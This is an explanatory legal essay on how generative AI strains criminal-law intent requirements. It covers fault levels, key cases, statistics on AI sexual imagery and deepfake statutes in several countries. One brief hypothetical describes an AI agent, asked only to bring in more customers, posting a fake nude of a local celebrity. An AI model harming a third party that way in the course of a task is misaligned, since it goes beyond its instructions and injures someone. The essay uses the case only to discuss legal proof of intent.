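# Intent requirements in law when AI makes harmful outputs cheap to produce

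## What does it mean for the law to require intent?

An intent requirement is a rule of criminal law under which a court may convict people only if the prosecution proves what they meant, knew or foresaw, as well as what they did. Murder, theft and fraud all have one. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound and code on request, let almost anyone make a fake nude photograph or malicious software at very little cost. Legislators have responded with offences that require weaker proof of a state of mind, or none. Courts developed the ordinary rules mostly decades ago, in cases about house fires, rented farmhouses and scrap metal.

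Criminal lawyers divide an offence into two parts. The conduct element, or actus reus, is the act, omission or state of affairs that the offence forbids. The fault element, or mens rea, is the state of mind, or the carelessness, that the prosecution must also prove. In theft, the conduct is taking someone else's property and the fault is the dishonest aim of keeping it. *Four functions of mens rea* (Chan and Simester, 2011) gives the usual reason for requiring both, which is that a criminal conviction marks a person as morally bad, and causing harm does not by itself justify that.

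### The ladder of fault

Courts in the English tradition long sorted crimes into those of "general intent" and those of "specific intent", labels that *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) describes as vague and confusing. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, offered a replacement in its *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose fault provisions show the code's influence.

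The Code's drafters broke each offence into elements (the nature of the conduct, its results, and the surrounding circumstances) and attached a state of mind to each one. Antill, in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls this "element analysis" a major innovation. Under this approach, the question of whether someone acted with intent is incomplete until it specifies which element they intended. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a fifteen-year-old intends the sale but may not know the buyer's age.

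A warehouse fire that kills a night watchman can illustrate the four levels of culpability. The arsonist acts purposely if killing the watchman is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly if he wants only the insurance money but is aware that the watchman is practically certain to die. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that someone is inside, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts negligently if he fails to notice that risk when he should have, and the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

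Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a killer who acted on purpose cannot escape a charge of reckless killing by saying that he was not reckless. Deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact does not help an accused much either, because under the Code a person who is aware of a high probability that the fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes the opposite. The required state of mind concerns facts, so not knowing that the act was a crime is normally no defence.

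### Intending what one does not want

English judges struggled for nearly forty years to draw the line between the top two rungs. In a murder case reported in 1961, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, treated a man as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that in 1967. In another murder case, reported in 1975, a woman had burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her conviction by three to two, but the three judges in the majority disagreed on whether she had to foresee death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk.

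The House of Lords adopted a stricter test in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). If the accused did not aim at a result, a jury may find that he intended it only if he foresaw it as virtually certain. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to do serious harm, but the trial judge told the jurors they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, thought that "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter.

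Lawyers call this second kind of intention oblique intent. Lord Steyn admitted that the test has a drawback: a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may not be guilty of murder. He accepted this because manslaughter can also bring a life sentence. If the accused does aim at the result, its likelihood is irrelevant. *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, Oxford University Press's companion to a criminal law textbook, gives the example of Peter, who intends to kill an enemy when he puts peanut oil on her toothbrush hoping that she is allergic and will die, even though he thinks the chance is small.

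The *Model Penal Code* also covers oblique intent, but classifies it as knowledge, because its drafters defined "intentionally" to mean purposely. The word "intent" alone can therefore cover more in an English statute than in an American one that uses the Code's definitions. Even within English law, the word may not always mean the same thing, and Lord Steyn limited his own ruling to murder.

Many civil-law systems, the code-based systems of continental Europe and much of the rest of the world, set the threshold lower still. Under their concept of dolus eventualis, a person acts intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept it. Article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) explicitly treats such a person as acting wilfully and requires no particular degree of probability. A Swiss court hearing Woollin's case would have asked whether he accepted that the child might be badly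 hurt.

Dolus eventualis differs from recklessness because it requires the accused to accept the possible harm. If the arsonist thinks the watchman may be inside and accepts that the man may die, he intends the death in the Swiss sense. If he sees the same danger but trusts that the man has gone home, he is at most negligent in Switzerland, while an American court could call him reckless. Acceptance is hard to prove because few people announce it, so a court has to infer it from how obvious the danger was and what the accused did about it.

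### Possession, further aims and the burden of proof

*R. v. Lambert* (2001), an English drug case, contains three more of the legal devices that legislators now use against AI output. In it, the House of Lords heard the appeal of a man serving seven years for possessing cocaine with intent to supply it.

His offence was possession, which means having a forbidden thing whether or not anyone ever uses it. The *Model Penal Code* treats possession as an act only if the holder knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it.

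The words "with intent to supply" add an ulterior purpose, an aim beyond the act itself. The prosecution must prove that he meant to pass the cocaine on, but the crime is complete even if he never does.

Lambert's defence was that he neither knew nor had reason to believe that he was carrying a controlled drug. The trial judge told the jury that Lambert had to prove this. A reverse burden like this one requires the accused to prove a defence, usually on the balance of probabilities, that the prosecution would otherwise have to disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Under an evidential burden, the accused need only point to enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. One question before the Lords was which of the two burdens the drug statute imposed.

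### Strict liability

Strict liability goes further and removes the fault element from at least one part of the offence. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the American version to an 1849 Connecticut case, in which a tavernkeeper was guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard whether or not he knew the buyer was one. In the 1860s, Massachusetts courts held that the state could convict a seller of adulterated milk without proving that he knew about the adulteration. The Supreme Court called these "public welfare offenses" and said they were tolerable because the seller can usually prevent the harm with reasonable care, the penalty is commonly small, and a conviction does no grave damage to his reputation. Such offences remain common in regulation. In 2020, the UKSC Blog reports, the UK Supreme Court held that two slaughterhouse offences under animal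 welfare rules were strict, so the prosecution did not have to prove even negligence.

Strict liability offences usually still require some mental element. In *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of three men who had carried the flag of the PKK, a banned Kurdish organisation, at a demonstration in London. The offence was to carry an article in public in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of support for such a group, with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The trial court had made no finding on whether the men knew what the flag was. The Supreme Court held that this did not matter, but that they did have to know they were carrying a flag. The judges explained that you commit no offence if a stranger puts one in your backpack without your noticing.

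### When the statute is silent

Legislators often define a crime without specifying a state of mind, and courts then presume that some fault is necessary. In 1948, Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector, took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He acted openly and told investigators that he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider that belief, and Morissette was convicted. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Congress had adopted the crime of stealing from the common law, where it had always required a guilty intent, so leaving intent out of the statute did not remove the requirement.

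The Court itself limited that reasoning, saying that silence may mean something different where the legislature creates an offence "new to general law". An offence of generating a synthetic image has no common-law predecessor that could supply a fault element.

The English presumption is broader. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), Lord Reid held that where a section does not mention fault, the courts must read in words that require it. Stephanie Sweet had rented a farmhouse, let out its rooms and visited occasionally to collect her post and the rent. After police found cannabis there, magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises where people smoked it, although everyone agreed that she had known nothing about it. The House of Lords quashed the conviction.

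The prosecution's argument in that case resembles the one for strict offences today. The prosecution argued that cannabis is easy to smoke unseen, so a law that requires proof of knowledge will let too many people escape conviction. Strict liability puts pressure on careless landlords, and a court can always discharge the innocent without punishment. Lord Reid replied that hundreds of thousands of people sublet rooms or take in lodgers, and that no amount of vigilance could protect them from this offence. He also thought Parliament had options between requiring full proof of fault and requiring none, such as shifting the burden of proof to the accused or making gross negligence the test.

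The presumption is still only a way of reading statutes. In *Pwr* the judges called it strong and said that only express words or a compellingly clear implication could displace it, but they found such an implication in the flag offence.

Elsewhere, criminal codes set the default. Under section 15 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), only intentional conduct is criminal unless a statute expressly provides for negligence, and under section 16 a person unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lacks intention. The Code does not define intention. Under article 13 of the Korean *Criminal Act* (1953), which legislators reworded in December 2020, an act done in ignorance of the facts that make up the crime is likewise not punishable unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 14 allows punishment for negligence only where a statute prescribes it. The *Model Penal Code* sets its default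 at recklessness. It does not require fault for minor "violations" or for offences outside the Code whose legislators plainly intended absolute liability. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* enacts much the same scheme, requiring fault for murder, felonies and misdemeanours but not for violations.

### What the fault element is for

*A Functional Analysis of Criminal Law* (Robinson, 1994) separates three functions of criminal law: announcing what is forbidden, deciding which violations deserve liability, and grading them. A fault element, such as intent, can play a role in each function.

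Sometimes intent is what makes an act wrong. Carrying a crowbar at night is lawful, for example, but may be unlawful if the carrier means to break into a house. Theorists dispute how often fault makes an act wrong, and some would limit its role to measuring blame. It is less controversial that fault requirements protect the innocent, as they did Morissette and Sweet. Fault also grades offences, as in *Woollin*, where it separated murder from manslaughter. Legislators can also split one kind of conduct into two offences according to fault. Suki, in an essay for LawTech.Asia on generative AI, describes such a pair in Singapore's harassment statute. Section 3 covers insulting communications that the sender intends to cause distress, and section 4 covers those merely likely to cause it.

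So the effect of dropping a fault element depends on the element's function. If the conduct is wrong whoever does it, a legislature that drops a purpose requirement may lose only some precision in grading the offense. But if many people do the same thing innocently, dropping the requirement changes what the law forbids.

### Four people with the same picture

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and David each have the same fake nude picture of a colleague on their phones. Anna made it with an AI tool to humiliate the colleague. Ben made his copy with the same tool as a joke. Carla received it unasked in a group chat and opened the message. David belongs to the chat but never opened the message, and does not know that his phone saved the file. The colleague finds out and is humiliated. Suppose also that a legislature is drafting a statute that forbids having such a picture if it humiliates the person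 shown, and must still choose the fault element for the humiliation.

| Fault element | Anna | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge, or oblique intent | Guilty | Only if he saw humiliation as practically certain | Only if she kept it, seeing the same | Not guilty |
| Dolus eventualis | Guilty | If he saw it as possible and accepted it | If she kept it on those terms | Not guilty |
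| Recklessness | Guilty | If he was aware of the risk | If she kept it despite a serious risk | Not guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty | Very probably guilty | If keeping it was grossly careless | Very probably not guilty |
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty once she has had time to delete it | Depends on what "having" means |

Anna is guilty on every row, so the choice affects only the grade of her offence. For Ben, it can decide whether he is guilty at all. His joke is not a defence in itself, but it means that humiliation was not his aim, so a statute limited to purpose would not cover him. If he planned to show the picture to the whole office with the colleague in the room, he probably knew the colleague would be humiliated. If he meant it for one friend, he may only have risked that result. An offence with an ulterior purpose, such as making the picture in order to distribute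 it, would cover Ben as easily as Anna, since a joke of this kind needs an audience.

If Carla deletes the picture as soon as she opens the message, she is not liable even under strict liability, provided the court follows the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on possession. If she opens the message and then forgets about the picture, she is liable under strict liability but probably not under a recklessness test.

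David is like the person with the flag in the backpack. He would not be liable under the reasoning in *Pwr*, because holding something implies knowing that one holds it. But legislators can remove that protection, and the *Model Penal Code* allows them to do so if they make the purpose plain. They could also keep it and reverse the burden of proof, so that David would have to prove that he never opened the chat.

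## Why does cheap generation put pressure on that requirement?

Anna and Ben used the same tool and got the same picture, so a prosecutor who has only the picture cannot tell that Anna wanted to humiliate the colleague and Ben wanted a laugh. This problem existed before generative AI, but the technology leaves courts with less evidence of purpose and increases the number of cases.

### What effort used to prove

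Making a convincing fake nude once took hours of skilled photo editing, or money to hire someone who had the skill. People rarely go to that much trouble on a whim, so the effort was evidence that the maker had a use for the picture. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. A prompt such as "put her in a bikini" was enough, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Someone might type that out of malice, or only to see whether it works.

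Making realistic pictures of one particular child takes slightly more work. Offenders do it with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing image model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that 20 to 30 photographs and as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary computer can be enough. Others can download a finished file instead. The foundation's analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum in December 2025.

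When output is cheap, people also tend to make it before they have a plan for it. Suppose it is an offence to make a certain kind of picture in order to distribute it. If Ben makes one on Monday because he is bored, and decides on Friday to send it round the office, he did not intend to distribute it when he made it. A separate offence of sending may cover what he did on Friday, but only if the police can trace the message. If he had paid a forger £300 for the picture on Monday, few jurors would believe that he had no plans for it.

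On X, generating an altered picture also published it, because Grok posted the result from its own public account. A user who knew that could hardly deny intending to publish. But Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok's app and website let people generate sexual content in private. The same prompt entered there does not show that the user meant to publish anything.

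Finally, a forger working alone had the whole mental state a prosecutor needed to prove, but AI generation can split it among several parties. The user who requests a picture knows who the woman is but may leave it to the system how undressed she ends up. The developer expects some misuse but has never heard of her, and the operator may learn of the picture only when she complains. X placed the responsibility on users, and its spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By contrast, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of a developer, OpenAI, in April 2026 after reviewing ChatGPT's exchanges with an account linked to a suspected gunman, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that its chatbot was not responsible.

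### How much there is

The available counts measure different things, and none of them counts offenders.

The Internet Watch Foundation counts items that its analysts have judged to be realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse. It found 8,029 in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (Desmarais, *Infinite violations*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to under 4,600. Images then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, from 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

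The Internet Watch Foundation also counts reports, each of which can contain many images. Reports with realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). All these totals depend on where the analysts look and what the public sends them. AI images were only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025 (*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*).

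The number of reports from children themselves is smaller. In the first half of 2026, British under-18s made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may not have been made with AI.

In the United States, technology companies and the public send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. NCMEC had earlier published a 2025 total of 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the reports in the lower 2025 total, only about 7,000 concern users who generated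 or possessed AI abuse material, and another 30,000 concern attempts to generate it. More than 200,000 contain too little information to show how anyone used AI.

There is no official count of sexual deepfakes of adults. The closest substitutes are two estimates for Grok, which posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of about three million sexualized images of men, women and children. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 images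 in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The centre counted swimwear as sexual, so its definition covers the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December. Neither estimate measures consent, and many of the images would fall outside an offence limited to nudity. The Grok numbers are therefore weak evidence of how many crimes people committed. They are much better evidence of how quickly output can grow, since it rose about fourteenfold within days of a feature becoming popular.

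The number of investigators has not grown in step with the output. NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026) records 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation of all kinds in 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. AI accounts for roughly one report in fifty, so most of the overload predates generative AI. But synthetic images take up a disproportionate amount of time, because an officer has to work out whether there is a real child to rescue. The Internet Watch Foundation says its experts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened.

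### An illustration of deterrence

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the chance of conviction by the penalty. The numbers that follow are invented to show how it works.

Suppose 1,000 people a year make a fake nude of someone they know, and the law forbids this only if their purpose is to humiliate. The police can investigate 100 of them and prove who made the picture in 80 cases. Prosecutors can prove the purpose in half of those, which gives 40 convictions. Each maker therefore has a 4% chance of a £5,000 fine, which is an expected fine of £200. Then the tool gets cheaper, and 10,000 people use it.

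| Situation | Makers | Cases investigated | Convictions | Chance of conviction | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% | £200 |
| Ten times the makers | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 0.4% | £20 |
| The same, with twice the investigators | 10,000 | 200 | 80 | 0.8% | £40 |
| The same, with purpose dropped and no new investigators | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 0.8% | £40 |
| Purpose dropped, with the time saved spent on more cases | 10,000 | 160 | 128 | 1.28% | £64 |

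Dropping the purpose requirement raises the expected fine as much as doubling the number of investigators would, and it costs the treasury nothing, which partly explains why legislators like it. The last row assumes that a case takes 40 hours, 15 of them spent proving purpose. Even without the requirement, the expected fine stays far below £200. Restoring it to £200 by hiring alone would take ten times as many investigators, or five times as many if the legislature also dropped the purpose requirement.

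The result depends on how often prosecutors fail to prove purpose. If they prove it in nine cases out of ten, dropping the purpose requirement adds only 11% to convictions. If they prove it in one out of ten, dropping the requirement multiplies convictions by ten and undoes the whole effect of the cheaper tool. Charging rates under England's old intimate-image offence are the closest thing to a real figure for this failure rate.

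The model counts all of the extra 40 people in the fourth row as gains. Some of them are like Anna, who had a purpose that nobody could prove, and others are like Ben, who never had that purpose.

The model makes other generous assumptions. It treats growth in output as growth in the number of makers, but some of the growth may come from the same people making more, who would run the same risk as before. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen creators generate large sets of images of one child. The model also assumes that makers weigh that risk, which is doubtful when most of the people police arrest are teenagers, as in South Korea's 2024 deepfake wave. Some obstacles to enforcement are also unrelated to fault. When Europol, the EU's police agency, helped 19 countries pursue a group distributing AI-generated abuse imagery in February 2025, it blamed its difficulties on the lack of national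 laws against such material. The operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests.

### What prompts and logs can prove

People who use AI tools write down what they want. Someone who edited a photo left behind a finished file, but someone who generates an image on a company's servers may also leave the prompt, the time and a named account.

In 2024 the U.S. Justice Department charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make thousands of realistic images of young children. Investigators recovered from his devices the "specific, sexually explicit text prompts" that he had allegedly typed, according to WPR's *People using AI to create child porn is a growing problem*. If prosecutors prove those allegations, he can hardly claim that he acted out of momentary curiosity, because the number of images can provide some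 of the evidence of intent that the effort of making them used to provide.

The most detailed use of chat logs comes from a South Korean murder case in which AI produced nothing illegal. Kim So-young, aged 20, gave several men drinks laced with a sedative, and two of them died. She said she had only meant to put them to sleep, as The Korea Times reported in *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). The police could have accused her of inflicting injury resulting in death, but they chose murder because of her online history, according to The Star's *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings in South Korea* (2026).

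Before meeting one of the victims in January, Kim So-young asked ChatGPT whether a person can die from taking too many sleeping pills. It replied that "in the worst case, it could result in death". Financial News (2026) reported that she also asked what sentence she might face for manslaughter, and that she left the man unconscious in a motel that day. In August 2026 a Seoul court sentenced her to life in prison for murder by dolus eventualis (Financial News, *Kim So-young, convicted in the 'Gangbuk motel murder' case, sentenced to life*, 2026). Both sides have appealed.

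The log fits that fault element closely. ChatGPT's answer is evidence that she foresaw death as possible, and the fact that she asked about sentences and then left suggests that she accepted it. The log would not have proved that she wanted the man dead, or that she thought his death virtually certain. A chat log's value as evidence therefore depends on which level of fault the prosecutor has to prove.

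The value of chat logs as evidence of intent also depends on how closely the conversation concerns the act. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of deliberately starting the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, in January 2025. They showed that he had used ChatGPT to make a picture of a burning city and had asked it "why am I so angry all the time?" The logs did not secure a conviction, according to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (2026). Many angry people never set fires, whereas Kim had asked about what she was about to do.

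Other American prosecutors have used the same kind of evidence. ABC 17 News reported that an affidavit in a Florida double murder case quotes the accused asking ChatGPT what happens if someone puts a human in a garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. In Tennessee, prosecutors used ChatGPT messages at a preliminary hearing against Darron Lee, a former American football player accused of killing his girlfriend. His lawyer called the case circumstantial, as IBTimes UK reported in *ChatGPT Messages Used as Evidence in First-Degree Murder Charges*.

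Apart from Anderegg's, these cases concern deaths or a fire, and the police had a suspect before they looked for the logs. When a fake nude is anonymous, they have to find the account first.

A prompt is also much better evidence of some states of mind than of others. "Remove her clothes" is close to conclusive evidence that the user meant to make a nude picture of her, which would establish the fault element of an offence of intentionally making one. It is weak evidence of whether he meant to humiliate her, since Anna and Ben could have typed identical words. Logs are therefore least useful for proving the ulterior purposes that legislators have been most inclined to drop from offences.

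In some cases there may be no useful log. LoRA files can run offline, and the Internet Watch Foundation notes that users can often strip out the metadata, the hidden record of which model and software made an image. Anderegg's case suggests that police can still recover prompts from a local model, but they need the suspect's devices. Reports from online services often lack prompts too. Of NCMEC's 400,000 reports for 2025, about 30,000 fall in the category that involves text prompts, while more than 145,000 concern altered abuse files with no prompt included. Police may be able to get more from the companies, one case at a time.

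Vague prompts make intent even harder to prove. If a user asks for a photograph to be "more exciting" and the system undresses the woman in it, the prompt proves at most that he took a risk. An instruction to an AI agent may not mention a picture at all. A shop owner might tell an agent to bring in more customers, and the agent might post a fake nude of a local celebrity. The owner's log contains an innocent request, and the agent's recorded reasoning is evidence of what the owner had in mind only if the owner read it.

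## What replaces intent in laws on sexual deepfakes?

When legislators remove the need to prove a motive to harm, they usually make the offence consent-based, which means it is a crime to make a fake nude of someone without their consent. Lack of consent is much easier to prove than motive. The colleague, for example, can testify that nobody asked her before Anna and Ben made their pictures of her.

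Such an offence still has a fault element. The accused must have meant to make or send the picture, and must have known, suspected or carelessly overlooked that the person shown did not consent. Legislatures differ on how much fault to require, and a few also require proof of harm. The UK Parliament has tried several versions for England and Wales since 2015.

### England: from distress to consent

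In 2015 Parliament made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of someone who appears in it and "with the intention of causing that individual distress". The maximum sentence was two years. A court could not find that intention merely because distress was a natural and probable consequence of the disclosure. So a man who showed his friends pictures of a former girlfriend to impress them could say in his defence that he had hoped she would never find out.

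The offence fitted cases involving angry former partners but few others. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) explains that the offence also required at least part of the image to have come from a camera, so it did not cover wholly generated images.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, reported "significant support" for reform in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) and recommended criminalising all intentional taking or sharing of intimate images without consent, "regardless of motivation". Parliament enacted the recommendation on sharing in the Online Safety Act 2023, which inserted section 66B into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 with effect from 31 January 2024. Section 66B covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" the victim, so it applies to fakes.

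A commits the basic offence in section 66B if A "intentionally shares" the picture, B does not consent, and "A does not reasonably believe that B consents". The maximum sentence is six months in prison. It rises to two years for two more serious versions of the offence, which are sharing "with the intention of causing B alarm, distress or humiliation" and sharing for the sexual gratification of A or someone else.

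So Parliament kept purpose as a way of grading the offence. It also made purpose less risky for prosecutors to allege, because jurors who are unsure about it can convict of the basic offence instead, whereas under the 2015 law they had to acquit. For the version about alarm, distress or humiliation, prosecutors don't have to prove anything about A's belief in consent, and someone who set out to humiliate B can hardly argue that he thought she had agreed to it.

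The words "does not reasonably believe" set a negligence standard. Suppose Ben assumes his colleague will not mind the picture because she laughed at a similar one last year, so he sends it round the office. His belief is honest, but if the court finds it unreasonable, he is guilty. The court must consider any steps he took to find out whether she consented, and he took none.

### England: punishing the maker

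None of this affected someone who made a fake and kept it. The Law Commission had advised against criminalising merely making an image. According to *Deepfakes or Deception. The Law on AI Generated Images*, by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, the Commission thought there would be too little evidence of harm to the victim if nobody shared the image or threatened to.

In April 2024 the Conservative government changed course. In a UK government press release, the minister for victims, Laura Farris, called creating deepfake sexual images unacceptable "irrespective of whether the image is shared". But in the same release the government promised to punish only people who made them "maliciously and without consent". Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill Debate* (2024) records that Farris opened the House of Commons debate on 15 May, and MPs agreed the clause that day.

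Under the text in the UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024), the maker of a sexual deepfake would have been guilty only if he intended to cause "alarm, distress or humiliation" or acted for sexual gratification. The penalty would have been a fine.

Those two purposes cover most makers. Even someone who makes fakes for money does so for a customer's gratification. The clause left out people who make a deepfake as a joke, out of curiosity or to see whether the software works. It would have had a larger effect on proof, because Anna could have claimed that her reasons were the same as Ben's. Howard Kennedy's *The regulatory gap in deepfake technology*, another law firm's commentary, raises the same doubt about how well the subject of a deepfake could prove the maker's purpose. The clause lapsed when the government called a general election.

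Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then introduced her own bill to make it an offence to create or solicit a fake without the consent of the person shown. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, wrote a briefing supporting it in November 2024. In January 2025 the new Labour government also announced offences of creating fakes. It had planned to put them in its Crime and Policing Bill, but Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* notes that it moved them into a data bill already before the Lords. That bill became law on 19 June 2025, and the new offences came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

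The delay mattered because users were asking Grok to undress women in the first days of January 2026, a month before creation became an offence. The sharing offence could already apply when Grok posted the result publicly, but neither offence applied when an adult user generated a picture of another adult in private and kept it.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added sections 66E to 66H to the 2003 Act. Under section 66E, a person commits an offence if they "intentionally" create a "purported intimate image" of another adult who does not consent, and do "not reasonably believe" that the adult consents. The offence requires no further purpose. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, whereas the 2024 clause allowed only a fine.

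A user must still "intentionally" create an intimate image to commit the offence, so someone who asks an AI tool to make a photograph "more exciting" and unexpectedly receives a nude has not committed it. A court might convict him if he knew that a nude was virtually certain, but seeing it as a possibility would not be enough. If he forwards the picture, he shares it intentionally and the older offence applies.

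Parliament also allowed a defence of reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove. An engineer who makes fakes of real people to test a detection program would have to show that this was a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define "reasonable excuse", but it requires the government to review the defence and report on it within two years of commencement, by February 2028.

Section 66F makes it an offence to request such an image, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever in the world the people asked are. McGlynn's briefing explains why campaigners wanted this through the case of a woman known as Jodie. A man posted her pictures and details on a deepfake forum, and someone else there made a deepfake video of her. The section covers any act that "could reasonably be taken to be a request", such as accepting an offer, and the request can be addressed to people in general. But the section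 is worded for requests made to people, so someone who types a prompt into an image generator is probably creating the picture under section 66E instead.

Unlike the sharing offence, the creation offence has no more serious version for a bad purpose. Anna and Ben face the same six months for making their pictures, and Anna faces two years only if she also shares hers to humiliate the colleague. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates offences of taking intimate photographs, not yet in force, which have more serious versions for bad purposes, as the sharing offence does. Once they are in force, a man who secretly photographs a naked woman to humiliate her will face two years, while a man who generates an equivalent picture for the same reason will face six months. The Act also creates an offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators".

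These offences apply in England and Wales. When SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, described the change, Scotland and Northern Ireland had no similar offence of creating sexual deepfakes, but both governments were considering one.

### South Korea removes the purpose of distribution

South Korea first legislated against sexual deepfakes in 2020, in article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. The article made it an offence to edit, synthesise or process someone's image, against that person's will, into a form that could cause sexual desire or shame, but only if the maker acted for the purpose of distributing the result. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.

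That requirement would have protected Ben, who was bored and made his picture before he thought of sending it to anyone. It also protected someone who made fakes of a dozen classmates for himself.

In September 2024, during a public outcry over sexual deepfakes of students and teachers circulating on Telegram, South Korea's National Assembly removed the requirement that the maker intend to distribute the fake. It also raised the maximum prison sentence from five to seven years and made it a crime to possess or view such material. The changes took effect in October.

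Korean law has no equivalent of English law's "does not reasonably believe". The fault element comes from the *Criminal Act*'s general rule on ignorance of the facts, so the maker must know that the person depicted is unwilling, or at least see this as possible and accept it. On this point prosecutors must prove more in Korea than in England, even though the Korean maximum sentence is fourteen times as long. Someone who carelessly assumes that a colleague will not mind therefore has a better defence in Korea than in England.

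### Other substitutes: recklessness, publicity and harm

Australia's federal government promised in May 2024 to "ban the creation and non-consensual distribution of deepfake pornography" (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 81*, 2024). The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 is narrower. It makes it an offence to use a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material depicting an adult, if the sender knows that the person does not consent to the transmission or is reckless about whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Creating the material is not a federal crime by itself, probably because the constitution gives the federal parliament power over telecommunications but no general power over crime.

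State legislators can fill that gap. Victoria has punished the production of intimate images, including digitally created ones, since its 2022 reforms. New South Wales followed in 2025 with the Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images and Audio Material) Act, which extended its existing offences to wholly generated images. Anyone who intentionally produces or distributes such an image is guilty if they know that the person depicted does not consent or are reckless about it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

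Recklessness differs from the English standard when the person never considers consent. If Ben realises that the colleague might object and goes ahead anyway, he is guilty in both Sydney and London. If he never considers whether she agrees, an English court will almost certainly find that he had no reasonable belief in consent, but an Australian prosecutor applying the ordinary federal definition of recklessness has to show that he was aware of a substantial risk that she did not consent.

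The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, still requires a link to harm. It punishes anyone who knowingly uses an online service to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. The prosecution must also prove that the publication "is intended to cause harm" or that it causes harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern.

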